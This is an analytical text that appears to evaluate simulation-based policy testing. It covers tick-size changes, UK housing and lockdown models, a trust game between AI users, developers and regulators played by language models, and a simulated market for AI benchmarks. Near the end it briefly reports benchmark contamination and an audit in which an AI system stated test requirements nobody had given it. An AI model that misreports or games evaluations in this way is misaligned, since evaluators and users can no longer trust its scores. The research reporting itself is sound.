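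Averaged over all four stocks and three types of market, the simulated spreads fell by about 52%, close to the real figure. But that average combines falls of more than 90% for two stocks with a rise of at least 22% for another, so the agreement may be luck. The method's success with the 1997 change was poor evidence that it would work for a much smaller tick.

### The Tick Size Pilot

Comparing a market before and after a rule change does not show what would have happened without the change. The SEC later addressed this problem more directly with an experiment. In 2012 Congress asked the agency to study whether one-cent ticks gave market makers too little reason to trade the shares of small companies. The resulting Tick Size Pilot began in October 2016. It raised the tick to five cents for about 1,200 stocks and kept it at one cent for a control group of about 1,200 others.

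Rindi and Werner (2017), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, describe three test groups of about 400 stocks each:

- In one group, traders had to quote prices in steps of five cents but could still trade at prices in between.
- In another, both quotes and most trades had to be in steps of five cents.
- The last group followed both of these rules, and brokers also generally had to send orders to markets that displayed their quotes publicly, unless they could offer a meaningfully better price elsewhere.

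Rindi and Werner compared the eight weeks before the change with eight weeks after it. They subtracted the before-and-after difference in the control stocks from that in the test stocks, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally. The rule on quotes widened the average quoted spread by 1.45 cents, or 17%, and the effective spread by 46%. The number of shares on offer at the best prices nearly quadrupled, and market makers' potential profits per trade rose by about 40%. The other two rules affected quotes much less.

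These averages combined opposite effects. Among stocks whose spread had been five cents or less, the quoted spread more than doubled, because it could not be narrower than the new tick. Among stocks whose spread had been at least ten cents, it fell by 12%. Barardehi, Dixon and colleagues (2022), in *Tick Sizes and Market Quality*, found a similar pattern and explained it as a trade-off. A large tick stops prices from settling where supply meets demand, but it also discourages traders from undercutting one another by trivial amounts. The second effect matters more when the spread is many ticks wide.

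This supports the mechanism behind the parasites in the Nasdaq model, at least for stocks with wide spreads. Other results are less favourable to the model. Trading volume in the test stocks did not change significantly compared with the control group, which makes a large effect of tick size on volume less plausible. Some studies found that the pilot made prices more accurate, some that it made them less accurate, and some that it had no effect, so even an experiment did not settle how tick size affects price discovery. The pilot also covered only smaller companies and took place when computers handled far more of the trading than in 2001.

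The pilot measured how real traders responded, including in ways nobody had thought to model. Spreads also widened by 21% in the control stocks, whose tick had not changed. Rindi and Werner compared these with similar stocks outside the pilot and concluded that most of the increase was a side effect of the experiment. Market makers may have moved their business to the test stocks, where profits were higher. If so, the figure of 1.45 cents understates the pilot's full effect on the test stocks, whose spreads widened by about 3.2 cents in total. The same problem could arise in any trial where firms under a new rule compete with firms outside it, including a staged pilot of AI systems. The Nasdaq model could not have shown this side effect because it contained only one stock.

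Such experiments are expensive. Greenwich Associates' *Lessons We Can Learn from the Failure of the Tick Size Pilot* (2018) cites estimates that the pilot cost investors between $350 million and $900 million over two years, excluding the industry's spending on new software. Researchers can try many tick sizes in a simulation without making trading more expensive for anyone, so simulation is a sensible way to choose which rules to test in a real market.

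### What made the prediction testable

The Nasdaq project is most valuable for the last of the four questions for a simulated policy test, whether a model has predicted an intervention's effect in advance. An answer was possible because Nasdaq's trading rules were explicit enough to write into software and its audit trail showed how individual market makers behaved. Outkin notes that such data are generally unavailable. He later used a set of models from the simulation to reproduce prices on the London Stock Exchange without such records, though matching existing prices is easier than forecasting new ones.

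In June 2000 the SEC ordered the markets to complete the switch to decimal prices by 9 April 2001. Afterwards, researchers who had no part in the model could measure spreads and volume from records of trades and quotes.

Even under these conditions, the causes of the fall in trading costs were hard to separate. Electronic networks handled about 9% of trading in Nasdaq stocks in 1996 and 40% in 2003, and GAO could not say how much of the fall was due to decimal prices. Outkin lists ways people can escape a model's predictions after a rule changes, such as leaving the market, setting up a rival trading venue or influencing the regulator.

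Modellers may soon have another chance to forecast the effects of a change in tick size. In 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent tick for some stocks, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the SEC has delayed the change until November 2027. Before then, anyone with a simulated stock market could publish a numerical forecast of the spread and say what result would prove it wrong.

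## Case: mortgage limits and lockdowns in models fitted to national data

Nasdaq's audit trail covered the dealers in one market. To simulate a policy for a whole country, modellers need similar records on households and businesses, and official statistics come closest. Farmer and several groups of co-authors have used such data to model the UK housing market, UK output during the first Covid-19 lockdown, and the epidemic and economy of New York. Because these models represent real places, modellers can compare the results with real figures.

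### A housing market built from household records

In October 2014 the Bank of England barred lenders from giving more than 15% of their new mortgages to people borrowing at least 4.5 times their income. Economists call such rules macroprudential because the rules aim to make the whole financial system safer.

This rule restricts some buyers but not others, so a model with a single representative household cannot easily capture it. Baptista, Farmer and colleagues built an alternative with economists at the Bank, described in *Macroprudential policy in an agent-based model of the UK housing market* (2016). It has 10,000 households, each representing 2,700 real ones, a single bank that represents all mortgage lenders, and a central bank that sets the rules. Households age, earn, save and die, leaving their property to another household chosen at random.

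Each month, every household that needs a home goes through these steps:

1. It sets a budget for buying, typically about 4.5 times its income, and raises the budget if it expects house prices to grow.
2. It lowers the budget if the bank will not lend enough.
3. It works out what quality of house the budget would buy, and compares R, the yearly cost of renting such a house, with C, the yearly cost of owning it. C is the mortgage payments minus the expected rise in the house's value.
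4. It decides to buy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − C)/3,500)), and otherwise looks for somewhere to rent.

A household has a 50% chance of choosing to buy if renting and owning cost the same, and a 73% chance if owning is £3,500 a year cheaper. Households expect house prices to grow half as fast as they did over the past year.

About 4% of households are buy-to-let investors, who buy homes to rent them out. Together they own a quarter of the housing. Half of these landlords care equally about rent and rising prices, while the rest care mostly about rising prices.

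Without regulation, the bank lends a home buyer the smallest of three amounts: 90% of the home's price, six times the buyer's income, or the loan whose repayments would take half of the buyer's disposable income. Suppose a household has savings of £30,000 and an income of £40,000, and the repayment limit doesn't constrain it. With its savings as a 10% deposit, it could borrow £270,000 under the first limit, but the second reduces this to £240,000. If the central bank capped loans at 3.5 times income, the household could borrow only £140,000, unless the bank made it one of the permitted exceptions.

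Baptista and colleagues took many of the rules directly from data. They used property listings to work out how often sellers cut their prices, and records of individual mortgages to work out how large a deposit buyers at each income level paid. Where they had no suitable data, they adjusted the numbers until the model's averages roughly matched the housing indicators that the Bank monitors.

Fitting the 2016 model to data did not remove all the guesswork. In *Heterogeneous effects and spillovers of macroprudential policy in an agent-based model* (2022), Carro, Hinterschweiger and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2016 model, present a later version. They say the 2016 team set many parameters by hand and did not disclose some of them. The later version estimates or calibrates all its parameters systematically.

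The model generates booms and busts without outside shocks. Rising prices lead households to expect further rises, so more of them try to buy. When Baptista and colleagues set expected price growth to zero, the cycles almost disappeared. The model also produced a link between credit and house prices that nobody had written into it. A 1% increase in credit growth went with a 0.13% increase in house-price growth, compared with an estimate of 0.2% for the United States.

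### What a loan limit did to buyers and landlords

In their policy experiment, Baptista and colleagues capped loans at 3.5 times income and exempted 15% of new mortgages. They chose this cap only for illustration, and it was stricter than the Bank's real rule. It reduced the standard deviation of house-price growth by about 10%, from 1.21 to 1.09 percentage points.

The cap did not apply to landlords, and average lending to them rose by 7.7%. Landlords can make the market less stable. In a separate experiment, increasing their share of households from 4% to 16% raised the standard deviation of quarterly price growth from 1.2% to 2.3%. The shift towards landlords under the cap was much smaller, and the cap still steadied prices overall.

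Carro and colleagues tested a similar cap and a strict limit on loan size relative to the price of the home. Both moderated the price cycle. They restricted first-time buyers more than people moving from one home to another, and they allowed landlords to buy more houses, which changed both supply and demand in the rental market. A limit aimed at one type of risky loan also affected other types, so a regulator who set each limit separately could misjudge their combined effect.

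These results are untested counterfactuals. Baptista and colleagues say forecasting is not the model's objective, and Carro and colleagues say they do not aim to evaluate the rules in force. Neither version includes mortgage defaults. When a household in the 2016 model cannot pay, the program gives it the money. The simulations therefore cannot show how far a limit protects banks from losses, one of the main reasons for having one. They are more useful for finding side effects, such as the gain to landlords, that a regulator might otherwise overlook.

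Other researchers have adapted the 2016 model to Hungary, Denmark and Italy. In *The impact of prudential regulations on the UK housing market and economy*, Bardoscia, Carro and colleagues (2025) placed a housing market inside a model of the wider economy. They tested a loan-to-income cap, higher capital requirements for banks, and the two together. Under the cap, house prices fell sharply relative to income, but so did the share of households that owned a home. A regulator who wanted to help people buy homes might therefore judge the cap differently from one who wanted to prevent a crash.

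### A forecast of the first lockdown

The UK went into lockdown on 23 March 2020. On 21 May, Farmer and his co-authors released *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), which forecast that UK GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. In August, the Office for National Statistics put the fall at 22.1%. The median forecast by institutions and financial firms in May was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England forecast a fall of about 30%.

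The official figure was uncertain. The ONS later revised the falls in the first and second quarters to 2.5% and 19.8%, a combined fall of about 21.8%, which is even closer to the forecast.

Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, explain how the model works and why the forecast did well. The model divides the economy into 55 industries, each with one representative firm, and has a single household. It is therefore much less varied than the housing model, although its firms also follow simple rules. Each industry's daily output is the smallest of three amounts:

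output = min(what its workers can produce, what its supplies allow, what customers order).

For example, suppose the restaurant industry has enough staff for 50% of its normal output, enough supplies for 80% and enough customers for 30%. It will produce 30%, lay off staff and order less food. Its suppliers then have fewer orders, and its former workers have less to spend.

Modeling what happens when supplies run out is difficult. Pichler and colleagues had 30 industry analysts rate which inputs each industry could do without for two months. In the original forecast, only a shortage of critical inputs could hold back production. A common alternative is to assume that an industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions, but then closing restaurants would stop steel production, because steel companies buy restaurant meals. Another common assumption lets firms replace one input with another,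 so that a steelmaker could make up for missing iron by buying more energy.

### Was the forecast lucky?

Pichler and colleagues reran the model with six versions of the lockdown and five assumptions about inputs, making 30 combinations. The two most extreme produced a fall in output of about 50%, while some of the mildest underestimated the fall by around 10 percentage points. The researchers had also improved their data on inventories and made small changes to the model since May. After these changes, the combination closest to the original forecast was more accurate for individual industries, but its error for total output rose from 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

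The original forecast also used the Italian government's list of essential industries to predict which UK industries would close. The UK ordered far fewer closures, mainly of non-essential shops, restaurants, hotels, and personal and recreational services. When Pichler and colleagues entered the UK's actual rules, the predicted fall was 8 to 12 points too small under four of the five assumptions about inputs.

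Their explanation is that many British firms, including carmakers, closed without being ordered to. Italy's list identified these firms better than the UK's own regulations did. The model estimated the output lost from closures quite well, but a modeller who knew only the text of the law would have got the closures wrong. A simulation of an AI law could fail in the same way if developers did more, or less, than the law required.

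Forecasts for individual industries were also much less accurate than the total. The average error was about 14 points, so overestimates and underestimates must have largely cancelled out. Even in the version that Pichler and colleagues selected afterwards, car production fell to 63% of its normal level, compared with just over 20% in reality. Air transport fell to about 50%, compared with an actual 3%.

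Some successes are harder to put down to luck. The lockdown hardly affected public administration or an industry group called "other science" directly. Public administration kept producing as normal, while other science fell to about 75% of normal because its business customers ordered less. The model reproduced this difference through the links between industries. The researchers had also chosen not to search for the settings that best fitted the data, since they had only one lockdown to learn from.

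### Comparing closures in New York

The UK forecast gave the combined effect of everything that happened in the spring of 2020, but a government choosing between policies needs to know the effect of each one. *The unequal effects of the health-economy tradeoff during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pangallo, Aleta and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a model of the New York metropolitan area.

The model has 416,442 simulated people, with ages, incomes, jobs and households that match census data. They meet at home, at school, at work, and in places such as shops and restaurants. The researchers used mobile-phone location data to estimate who was likely to meet whom. On each day, an infectious person passes the virus to a particular contact with probability

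1 − e^(−βw),

where β measures how infectious the person is and w how much contact the two have.

As reported deaths rise, fear leads people to spend less in customer-facing industries such as restaurants and entertainment, which then lay off workers. These layoffs affect the epidemic in turn, because workers who lose their jobs no longer meet people at work.

Pangallo and colleagues calibrated the model to deaths and six economic statistics from the first wave, then checked it against data they had not used in the calibration. The correlation between simulated and real changes in employment across industries was 0.82. The model also reproduced the finding that people on low incomes lost more jobs but cut their spending less than people on high incomes.

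The researchers then changed the policy and simulated the epidemic again. Every percentage in the table is a relative change, so 64% higher unemployment means the rate is 1.64 times as high.

| Change | Deaths | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Closing all non-essential businesses instead of none | 35% lower | 64% higher |
| Closing only customer-facing businesses instead of all non-essential ones | 4% higher | Much lower |
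| Starting two weeks later than in reality | 50% higher | About 2% lower |
| Starting two weeks later, when people are very fearful | 46% higher | 12% higher |

Closing factories and building sites in the simulation saved few lives because few infections happened at those workplaces, but it put many people out of work. Starting a lockdown late could be worse for both health and jobs because the larger epidemic frightened customers away. Low-income workers, many of whom worked in customer-facing industries, were hit hardest.

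All the comparisons in the table are counterfactuals, because New York went through the first wave only once. They also depend on how much fear reduced spending, which the data cannot determine. Spending fell partly because the authorities closed businesses and partly because people were afraid, and different combinations of the two could produce the same fall. In the calibrated model, fear alone reduced demand for customer-facing industries by 14% at the peak. Pangallo and colleagues say that this figure has no causal interpretation. If there had been no closures, fear would have had to be much stronger to explain the spending data.

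This affects the first row of the table most. If New Yorkers were more fearful than the calibrated model assumes, many would have stayed at home without any closures. The version without closures would then have had fewer deaths and more unemployment, so closing businesses would have made less difference to either.

The researchers tested fear at a tenth and at ten times the calibrated level, which reduced demand by 1% and 77% respectively. Stricter closures still led to fewer deaths and more unemployment. A policymaker can therefore trust the direction of these effects more than their size.

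### From a good forecast to a new policy

The four questions for a simulated policy test give different answers for the three models:

| | UK housing | UK output | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reproduce patterns its builders did not fit it to? | Some, such as the link between credit and prices | Many differences between industries, with some large misses | Yes, including job losses by industry |
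| Does the result survive other assumptions? | Price cycles depend on how households form expectations | No, the size of the fall varies greatly | The direction does, but the size depends on fear |
| Has it forecast new data? | No | Yes, for one quarter | No |
| Has it predicted an intervention's effect in advance? | No | Only together with the pandemic's other effects | No |

The UK output model comes closest to passing the last test. The country had never had such a lockdown, so the researchers could not extend past trends. But they published the forecast two months after the lockdown began, and nobody observed the UK economy in a pandemic without a lockdown. The researchers could therefore use the official figure to check the total fall in output, but not the part that the government's rules had caused.

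Lucas's argument implies that a longer record of accurate forecasts under existing policies would not solve this problem. Results for Austria show that a good record in normal times may reveal little about how a model will perform in a crisis. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) reports that an agent-based model's GDP forecasts had an average error of 0.42 percentage points in normal years, though this is hard to judge without the error of a simple statistical model for the same years. When the researchers simulated the pandemic in retrospect, the model's GDP fell by 4.62% in the first year, compared with an actual fall of 6.6%, and rebounded by 13.48% in the second, compared with an actual rebound of 4.6%.

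Pichler and colleagues have a reply to Lucas's objection, at least for emergencies. They argue that the pandemic came too suddenly for people's expectations to adjust much, so simple fixed rules are a reasonable approximation for a few months. They ended their simulations in June 2020, partly because firms can do without non-critical inputs only for a limited time.

This defence is much weaker for a mortgage limit or an AI licensing law, which may last for years. In the 2016 housing model, households expect prices to grow half as fast as they did last year, whatever the central bank announces. Real buyers might form their expectations differently once they understood that the limit was meant to prevent booms.

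Baptista and colleagues more modestly present their model as an additional tool that can help policymakers understand a policy's effects across the market. The evidence supports that use better than it supports relying on a particular number from the model. A stronger test of the pandemic models would have been to forecast, before the results were known, how output would differ between two similar regions with different closure rules.

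## Case: a trust game between AI users, developers and regulators

The housing and pandemic models drew on detailed records of households and industries. Nobody has comparable records of how AI developers behave under different laws, and Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) argue in *Media and responsible AI governance* that AI is changing too fast for governments to wait for such data. They propose starting from incentives instead. Researchers write down what each party gains or loses from every combination of choices, then work out whether developers would have reason to comply with a safety rule and regulators to enforce it.

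In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues set up a trust game between AI users, developers and regulators. An overlapping team, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, gave the three roles to large language models in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) and compared the models' choices with the theory's predictions.

### The payoffs

Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator, who choose as follows:

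- The user trusts the AI system and adopts it, or refuses it.
- The developer complies with the safety rules or cuts corners.
- The regulator is strict, which means it checks developers and punishes those who cut corners, or it is lenient.

A user who adopts a safe system gets a payoff of 4. The developer gets 4 from the sale, and the regulator also gets 4, because Alalawi and colleagues assume that its funding grows with adoption, for instance through a tax on AI sales. Complying lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5. Being strict lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5 in one version of the game and by 5 in another.

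The payoffs below are assumptions rather than estimates from data. If a strict regulator catches a developer cutting corners, the developer pays a fine of 1.5. The regulator spends a further 0.5 on the punishment and receives a reward, r, from the government. An unsafe system is worth 0.8 to the user in versions of the game where it is still somewhat useful, and −0.4 in versions where it does harm.

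When the user trusts the system, the payoffs are:

| Developer | Regulator | User | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff (enforcement costs 0.5) | Regulator's payoff (enforcement costs 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Strict | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Complies | Lenient | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cuts corners | Strict | 0.8 or −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + r | −1.5 + r |
| Cuts corners | Lenient | 0.8 or −0.4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

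When the user refuses, nobody earns anything, but the developer and the regulator still pay for any compliance or enforcement.

### When enforcement pays

Suppose first that users trust AI systems whatever the regulator does. Against a developer who cuts corners, a regulator gets 3 + r for being strict and 4 for being lenient, so it does better by being strict only if the reward r is more than 1. If enforcement costs 5, the reward has to be more than 5.5. A bigger fine doesn't change these thresholds, because the regulator doesn't keep the money.

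The reward also stops working once developers comply, because there is nobody to catch and a strict regulator earns 3.5 while a lenient one earns 4. Regulators then become lenient, developers cut corners again to save 0.5, and the reward is once more worth pursuing. Alalawi and colleagues found that, for some starting conditions, this cycle repeated indefinitely while users continued to trust.

Now suppose users know each regulator's record and trust a system only if its regulator is strict. A lenient regulator then earns nothing, because nobody adopts the AI it oversees. A strict regulator overseeing a compliant developer earns 3.5 after an enforcement cost of 0.5. The developer earns 3.5 by complying and 2.5 by not complying, and the user gets 4 by adopting the system and 0 by not adopting it. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so trust, compliance and enforcement sustain one another.

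With an enforcement cost of 5, the same strict regulator loses 1, so it prefers to be lenient and earn 0. Users then stay away and developers have no reason to comply.

Even at the low cost, a good outcome is not guaranteed. If users refuse, developers cut corners and regulators are lenient, everyone gets 0 and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone.

The result also depends heavily on how the regulator is funded. The threshold between a low and a high enforcement cost is 4, the regulator's income from adoption. A regulator with a fixed budget would receive the same income whether or not users adopted AI. Enforcing the rules against compliant developers would therefore always leave it 0.5 worse off, and conditional trust would give it no reason to enforce them.

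### From one encounter to a population

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when people copy others who are doing better. It doesn't require them to be fully rational or well informed. Alalawi and colleagues applied it to populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators. At each step, one individual looks at another in the same group and copies that individual's strategy with probability

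1 / (1 + e^(−0.1d)),

where d is how much more the other individual earns. If the other earns 3.5 more, the probability is 59%, compared with 50% if they earn the same. Individuals also occasionally try a strategy at random. Better strategies therefore tend to spread, but with many mistakes along the way, and the result is the share of time the populations spend in each combination of strategies.

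Behaviour now depends on how common each strategy is. Complying pays a developer only if

1.5 × (share of users who trust) × (share of regulators who are strict) > 0.5,

which means that the two shares multiplied together must exceed a third. If half of users trust and half of regulators are strict, the product is a quarter and developers do better by cutting corners. If both shares rise to 60%, the product is 0.36 and compliance pays.

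With unconditional trust, users adopted AI only in versions of the model where unsafe systems were still of some use. In those versions, developers cut corners unless enforcement was cheap and the regulator's reward was large, in which case the populations moved between several combinations of strategies. With conditional trust and cheap enforcement, the populations settled on trust, compliance and strict regulation, regardless of the size of the reward. When enforcement was expensive, they did not settle there, and users could end up even worse off than with unconditional trust because they turned down systems that would have been of some use.

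Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their capacity to evaluate AI systems, subsidise promising evaluators and help users find out which regulators are reliable. The calculation supports this advice only for a regulator whose income depends on users' trust.

### Language models in the three roles

Buscemi and colleagues kept the payoffs and replaced the populations with three language-model agents, one for each role. They used FAIRGAME, a program that turns a table of payoffs into written instructions and records what each agent chooses. In each game, all three agents ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral AI's Mistral Large. The agents could not communicate. They played either a single round or ten rounds in which they could respond to earlier choices.

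The table compares the most common outcomes of the single-round games with the evolutionary results.

| Users' trust and enforcement cost | Evolutionary game | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, 0.5 | Users trust only if unsafe AI is still useful; developers cut corners unless the reward is large | Users mostly refuse, with some full cooperation where unsafe AI is still useful | Close to GPT-4o |
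| Unconditional, 5 | Users trust only if unsafe AI is still useful; developers cut corners | Users mostly refuse | Trust, compliance and enforcement |
| Conditional, 0.5 | Trust, compliance and enforcement | Trust, compliance and enforcement | Users refuse, developers cut corners, regulators are lenient |
| Conditional, 5 | Cooperation mostly breaks down | More trust and compliance than in theory | Users refuse, developers cut corners, regulators are lenient |

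Some of these departures from theory cannot be sensible responses to the payoffs. When unsafe AI is worth 0.8, a user with unconditional trust gets at least 0.8 by adopting and 0 by refusing, so adopting is the better choice whatever the user expects developers and regulators to do. GPT-4o's users still mostly refused when enforcement was expensive.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflect both the game's payoffs and what they learned in training, such as surveys showing that the public only partly trusts AI. Their own results give some reason to doubt this hypothesis. Both models presumably learned from much the same public debate, yet in the game with unconditional trust and expensive enforcement, users played by GPT-4o refused to trust while those played by Mistral trusted. The agents may instead have misread the payoffs.

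In the ten-round games with unconditional trust, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o began by cooperating but cooperated less as the game went on, while users' trust stayed low. This differs from the usual pattern, in which repetition often makes cooperation easier because players can reward and punish one another. With Mistral, trust, compliance and enforcement dipped in the early rounds and then recovered.

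### Conditional trust: opposite answers from two models

The effect of conditional trust matters most for policy because conditional trust is the main remedy in the evolutionary game. Buscemi and colleagues warn in their abstract that it may damage cooperation, but their full results are mixed. In single-round games, it made GPT-4o's agents more trusting and more compliant at both enforcement costs. But it made Mistral's users refuse to trust, even at the low enforcement cost, where the theory predicts full cooperation.

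Discussing the ten-round games, Buscemi and colleagues report that, with both models, simulated users tended to withhold trust when it was conditional, although an earlier passage on Mistral suggests the opposite. A government that used GPT-4o to assess whether to publish regulators' records would thus have found support for the idea in the single-round game and evidence against it in the repeated one. With Mistral, the single-round game alone would have provided evidence against it.

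The team also gave the agents personalities in single-round games with conditional trust, low enforcement costs and harmful unsafe AI. In both models, most combinations of personalities led users to refuse the AI, developers to cut corners and regulators to be lenient. But the personalities nearly dictated the agents' choices. For example, the instructions for a risk-averse user included "you reject new AI systems to avoid uncertainty".

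Role descriptions can outweigh payoffs even when they are less direct. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had language models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in an environmental game. Adding personas changed how often the agents reached an equilibrium by up to 90 percentage points, even though they could see every payoff.

### Adding the media

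Conditional trust requires users to know how regulators behave. Balabanova and colleagues therefore added commentators, such as journalists, who can pay to investigate or else guess. A guess is wrong half of the time. Commentators gain a reputational reward for a correct recommendation and suffer a loss for a wrong one, so if all users follow them, investigating pays when

0.5 × (reward + loss) > cost of investigating.

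The reward and loss together must exceed 1 if an investigation costs 0.5, and 10 if it costs 5.

In the evolutionary version, reliable reporting on developers could replace enforcement. Users avoided developers whom the media had exposed, so developers complied to keep their customers even though regulators were lenient. Reporting on regulators instead gave users the information they needed for conditional trust and made strict enforcement worthwhile, unless enforcement was very expensive and unsafe AI still had some value.

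GPT-4o and Mistral Large reproduced part of this. Commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and developers mostly complied when the media were watching them. But when the media watched regulators instead, regulators stayed mostly lenient, contrary to the theory, and developers cooperated less.

One possible reason for such mismatches is the prompt, which Balabanova and colleagues published in full. Each agent reads that the regulator can trust developers or require verification, that the developer can move quickly or cautiously, and that the user can reject new AI systems or adopt them. It must then choose between "Option A" and "Option B", but the prompt doesn't include which behaviour each label stands for. The researchers chose neutral labels so that words like "trust" would not influence the models.

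The listed payoffs show that Option A stands for verification, caution and adoption, the behaviours the agent read about second. An agent that matched the labels to the story in order would have chosen the opposite of what it intended. Looking only at the payoffs would have avoided this mistake, but the story about AI would then have had no effect on the choice.

### Later versions of the game

Two later studies from overlapping teams left out language models and changed the assumptions of the game. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removed the regulator. Users could always adopt AI, never adopt it, pay for a fairly reliable news source, or follow a free one that was no better than chance. Cooperation evolved only if the paid source was accurate and cheap enough and safety did not cost developers too much.

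In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier games treated trust as a single decision to adopt AI. In their version, users deal with a developer repeatedly and show trust by checking its behaviour less often. The populations ended up in one of three states: unsafe AI that nobody used, unsafe AI that most people used, or safe AI that most people used. Reaching the safe state required a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checks easy enough for users to make at least occasionally.

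These results suggest that discerning users are valuable under more than one payoff table. But the penalty in Bashir and colleagues' model is automatic, so the original question of why a regulator would enforce the rules remains open.

GPT-4o and Mistral Large are now old models, and the closest test on newer ones uses a different game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model versions in a race between AI companies. In each round, a company advances by 1 if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it does not. The leader at the end wins a prize of 100, but the more often it chose unsafe development, the more likely it is to lose everything.

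Before interpreting any choices, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the race. Some models that recalled the rules well were poor at keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Supplying the correct arithmetic, or changing the form in which a model gave its answer, could change its later choices even under the same rules. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe development responded differently to their rivals. The problem of conflicting answers therefore persists in newer models. A similar check on the trust game would help show whether the users simulated by GPT-4o distrusted AI or misread the table.

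### What the simulation adds

A reader can work out the stable outcomes of the three-player game by hand. Computation is useful when researchers want to know how often a noisy population reaches each outcome, or when they add a fourth group. Balabanova and colleagues could not determine by algebra where mixed populations of commentators, users, developers and regulators would settle, so they solved the equations numerically. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues simulated individual users and developers to check that their equations for infinitely large populations also held for finite ones.

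Language models could in principle also add behaviour driven by factors the payoffs leave out, such as habit or suspicion. But a departure from theory is informative only if real people would depart in the same way. Buscemi and colleagues compared their agents with the theory but had no record of human choices in this game.

One agent per role also represents a population poorly. Buscemi and colleagues describe each agent as the average behaviour of a whole group, but developers' incentives depend on the mix of behaviours within each group. If half of users trust and half of regulators are strict, developers do better by cutting corners. A single simulated user must either trust or refuse, so the developer never faces that mix within a round. Repeating the game with the same model produces a range of answers, but that range may be much narrower than the one among millions of users. None of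 the agents copies a more successful neighbour, although such copying produces the evolutionary results. Pham and colleagues write of their own race that "prompted self-play trajectories are not samples from an evolutionary population".

The game has only one developer, so the developer has no rival to race against and users have no other product to switch to, unlike in richer simulated markets. The larger evolutionary populations have the same limitation, since each encounter still involves a single developer. Their members change strategy when the payoffs change, which partly answers the Lucas critique. But they can choose only from the listed strategies, and Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that a real company might also move to a country with weaker rules.

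The trust game has little empirical support when judged by the four questions for a simulated policy test. Its builders did not compare it with any real pattern of adoption or compliance, and it has not predicted new data or the effect of a new rule. Its central result holds under some changes to the theory, but it fails if the regulator has a fixed budget, and it can reverse when a different language model plays the roles.

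The game is still useful for exposing a proposal's assumptions. A legislator who plans to rely on a new AI regulator can ask what the regulator would gain by enforcing the rules once most developers comply. Researchers could also test conditional trust with human volunteers by paying them according to the game's payoff table and showing some of them the regulator's record.

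## Case: hidden test questions in a simulated market for AI models

In the trust game, a user can only adopt or refuse a single AI system. Real users choose among several, and many consult benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. High scores attract customers and investors, so developers have a reason to train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

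Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a widely used programming benchmark as "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a replacement. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which one AI system, in 23% of its attempts, stated test requirements that nobody had given it, while its predecessor never did.

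One remedy is to keep the questions secret. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulated AI market to test this. With secret questions, scores on most benchmarks gave users a better idea of how well a model would serve them, but scores on a few became more misleading.

### Scores, skills and satisfaction

The market has six developers, an evaluator that runs the benchmarks, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of users. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month.

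A developer's AI has a capability vector, a list of six numbers between 0 and 1 that give its skill in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (using tools to carry out tasks with several steps). Each benchmark has six weights that add up to 1 and set how much each skill counts. To get the score, the computer multiplies each skill by its weight and adds the results:

score = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₆w₆.

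The evaluator's measurement adds some random noise. It publishes each developer's best score so far, so published scores never fall.

Users also have weights, which represent what they need from an AI. The simulation calculates their satisfaction the same way, using their weights instead of the benchmark's. The table shows the starting values for one fictional developer, Orion Labs, with a medical benchmark and one group of users.

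| | Reasoning | Coding | Knowledge | Safety | Communication | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion Labs' skills | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Weights in the Clinical Reasoning benchmark | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Healthcare workers' needs | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Orion's expected score is 0.495, but healthcare workers' satisfaction with it is only 0.458, mainly because safety counts for more in their satisfaction than in the benchmark. If they were the only users, the gap between score and satisfaction would be 0.037.

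The full definition of the gap is the published score minus the average satisfaction of all user groups. Larger groups and groups whose needs resemble the benchmark's weights count for more in this average. A positive gap means the AI serves these users less well than its score suggests, and a negative gap means it serves them better. The gap widens as it moves away from zero in either direction.

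Nobody in the market can observe the gap. Scores, market shares and news are public, but each developer's plans and beliefs are private. The true skills, the benchmarks' exact weights and users' true satisfaction exist only inside the program. Users choose a developer based partly on the leaderboard and partly on their own experience, and some groups trust the leaderboard much more than others.

### How developers divide their budgets

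Every month, each developer splits its budget three ways:

- Research and development improves its AI's skills.
- Safety spending raises the safety skill and makes harmful incidents less likely.
- Product spending gives the developer a clearer picture of what users need and makes users less likely to leave.

A developer's budget depends on its market share and on money from funders, who respond to growth, press coverage and incidents. A successful developer can therefore fund further improvement, but with diminishing returns, because it needs four times the research budget to improve twice as fast.

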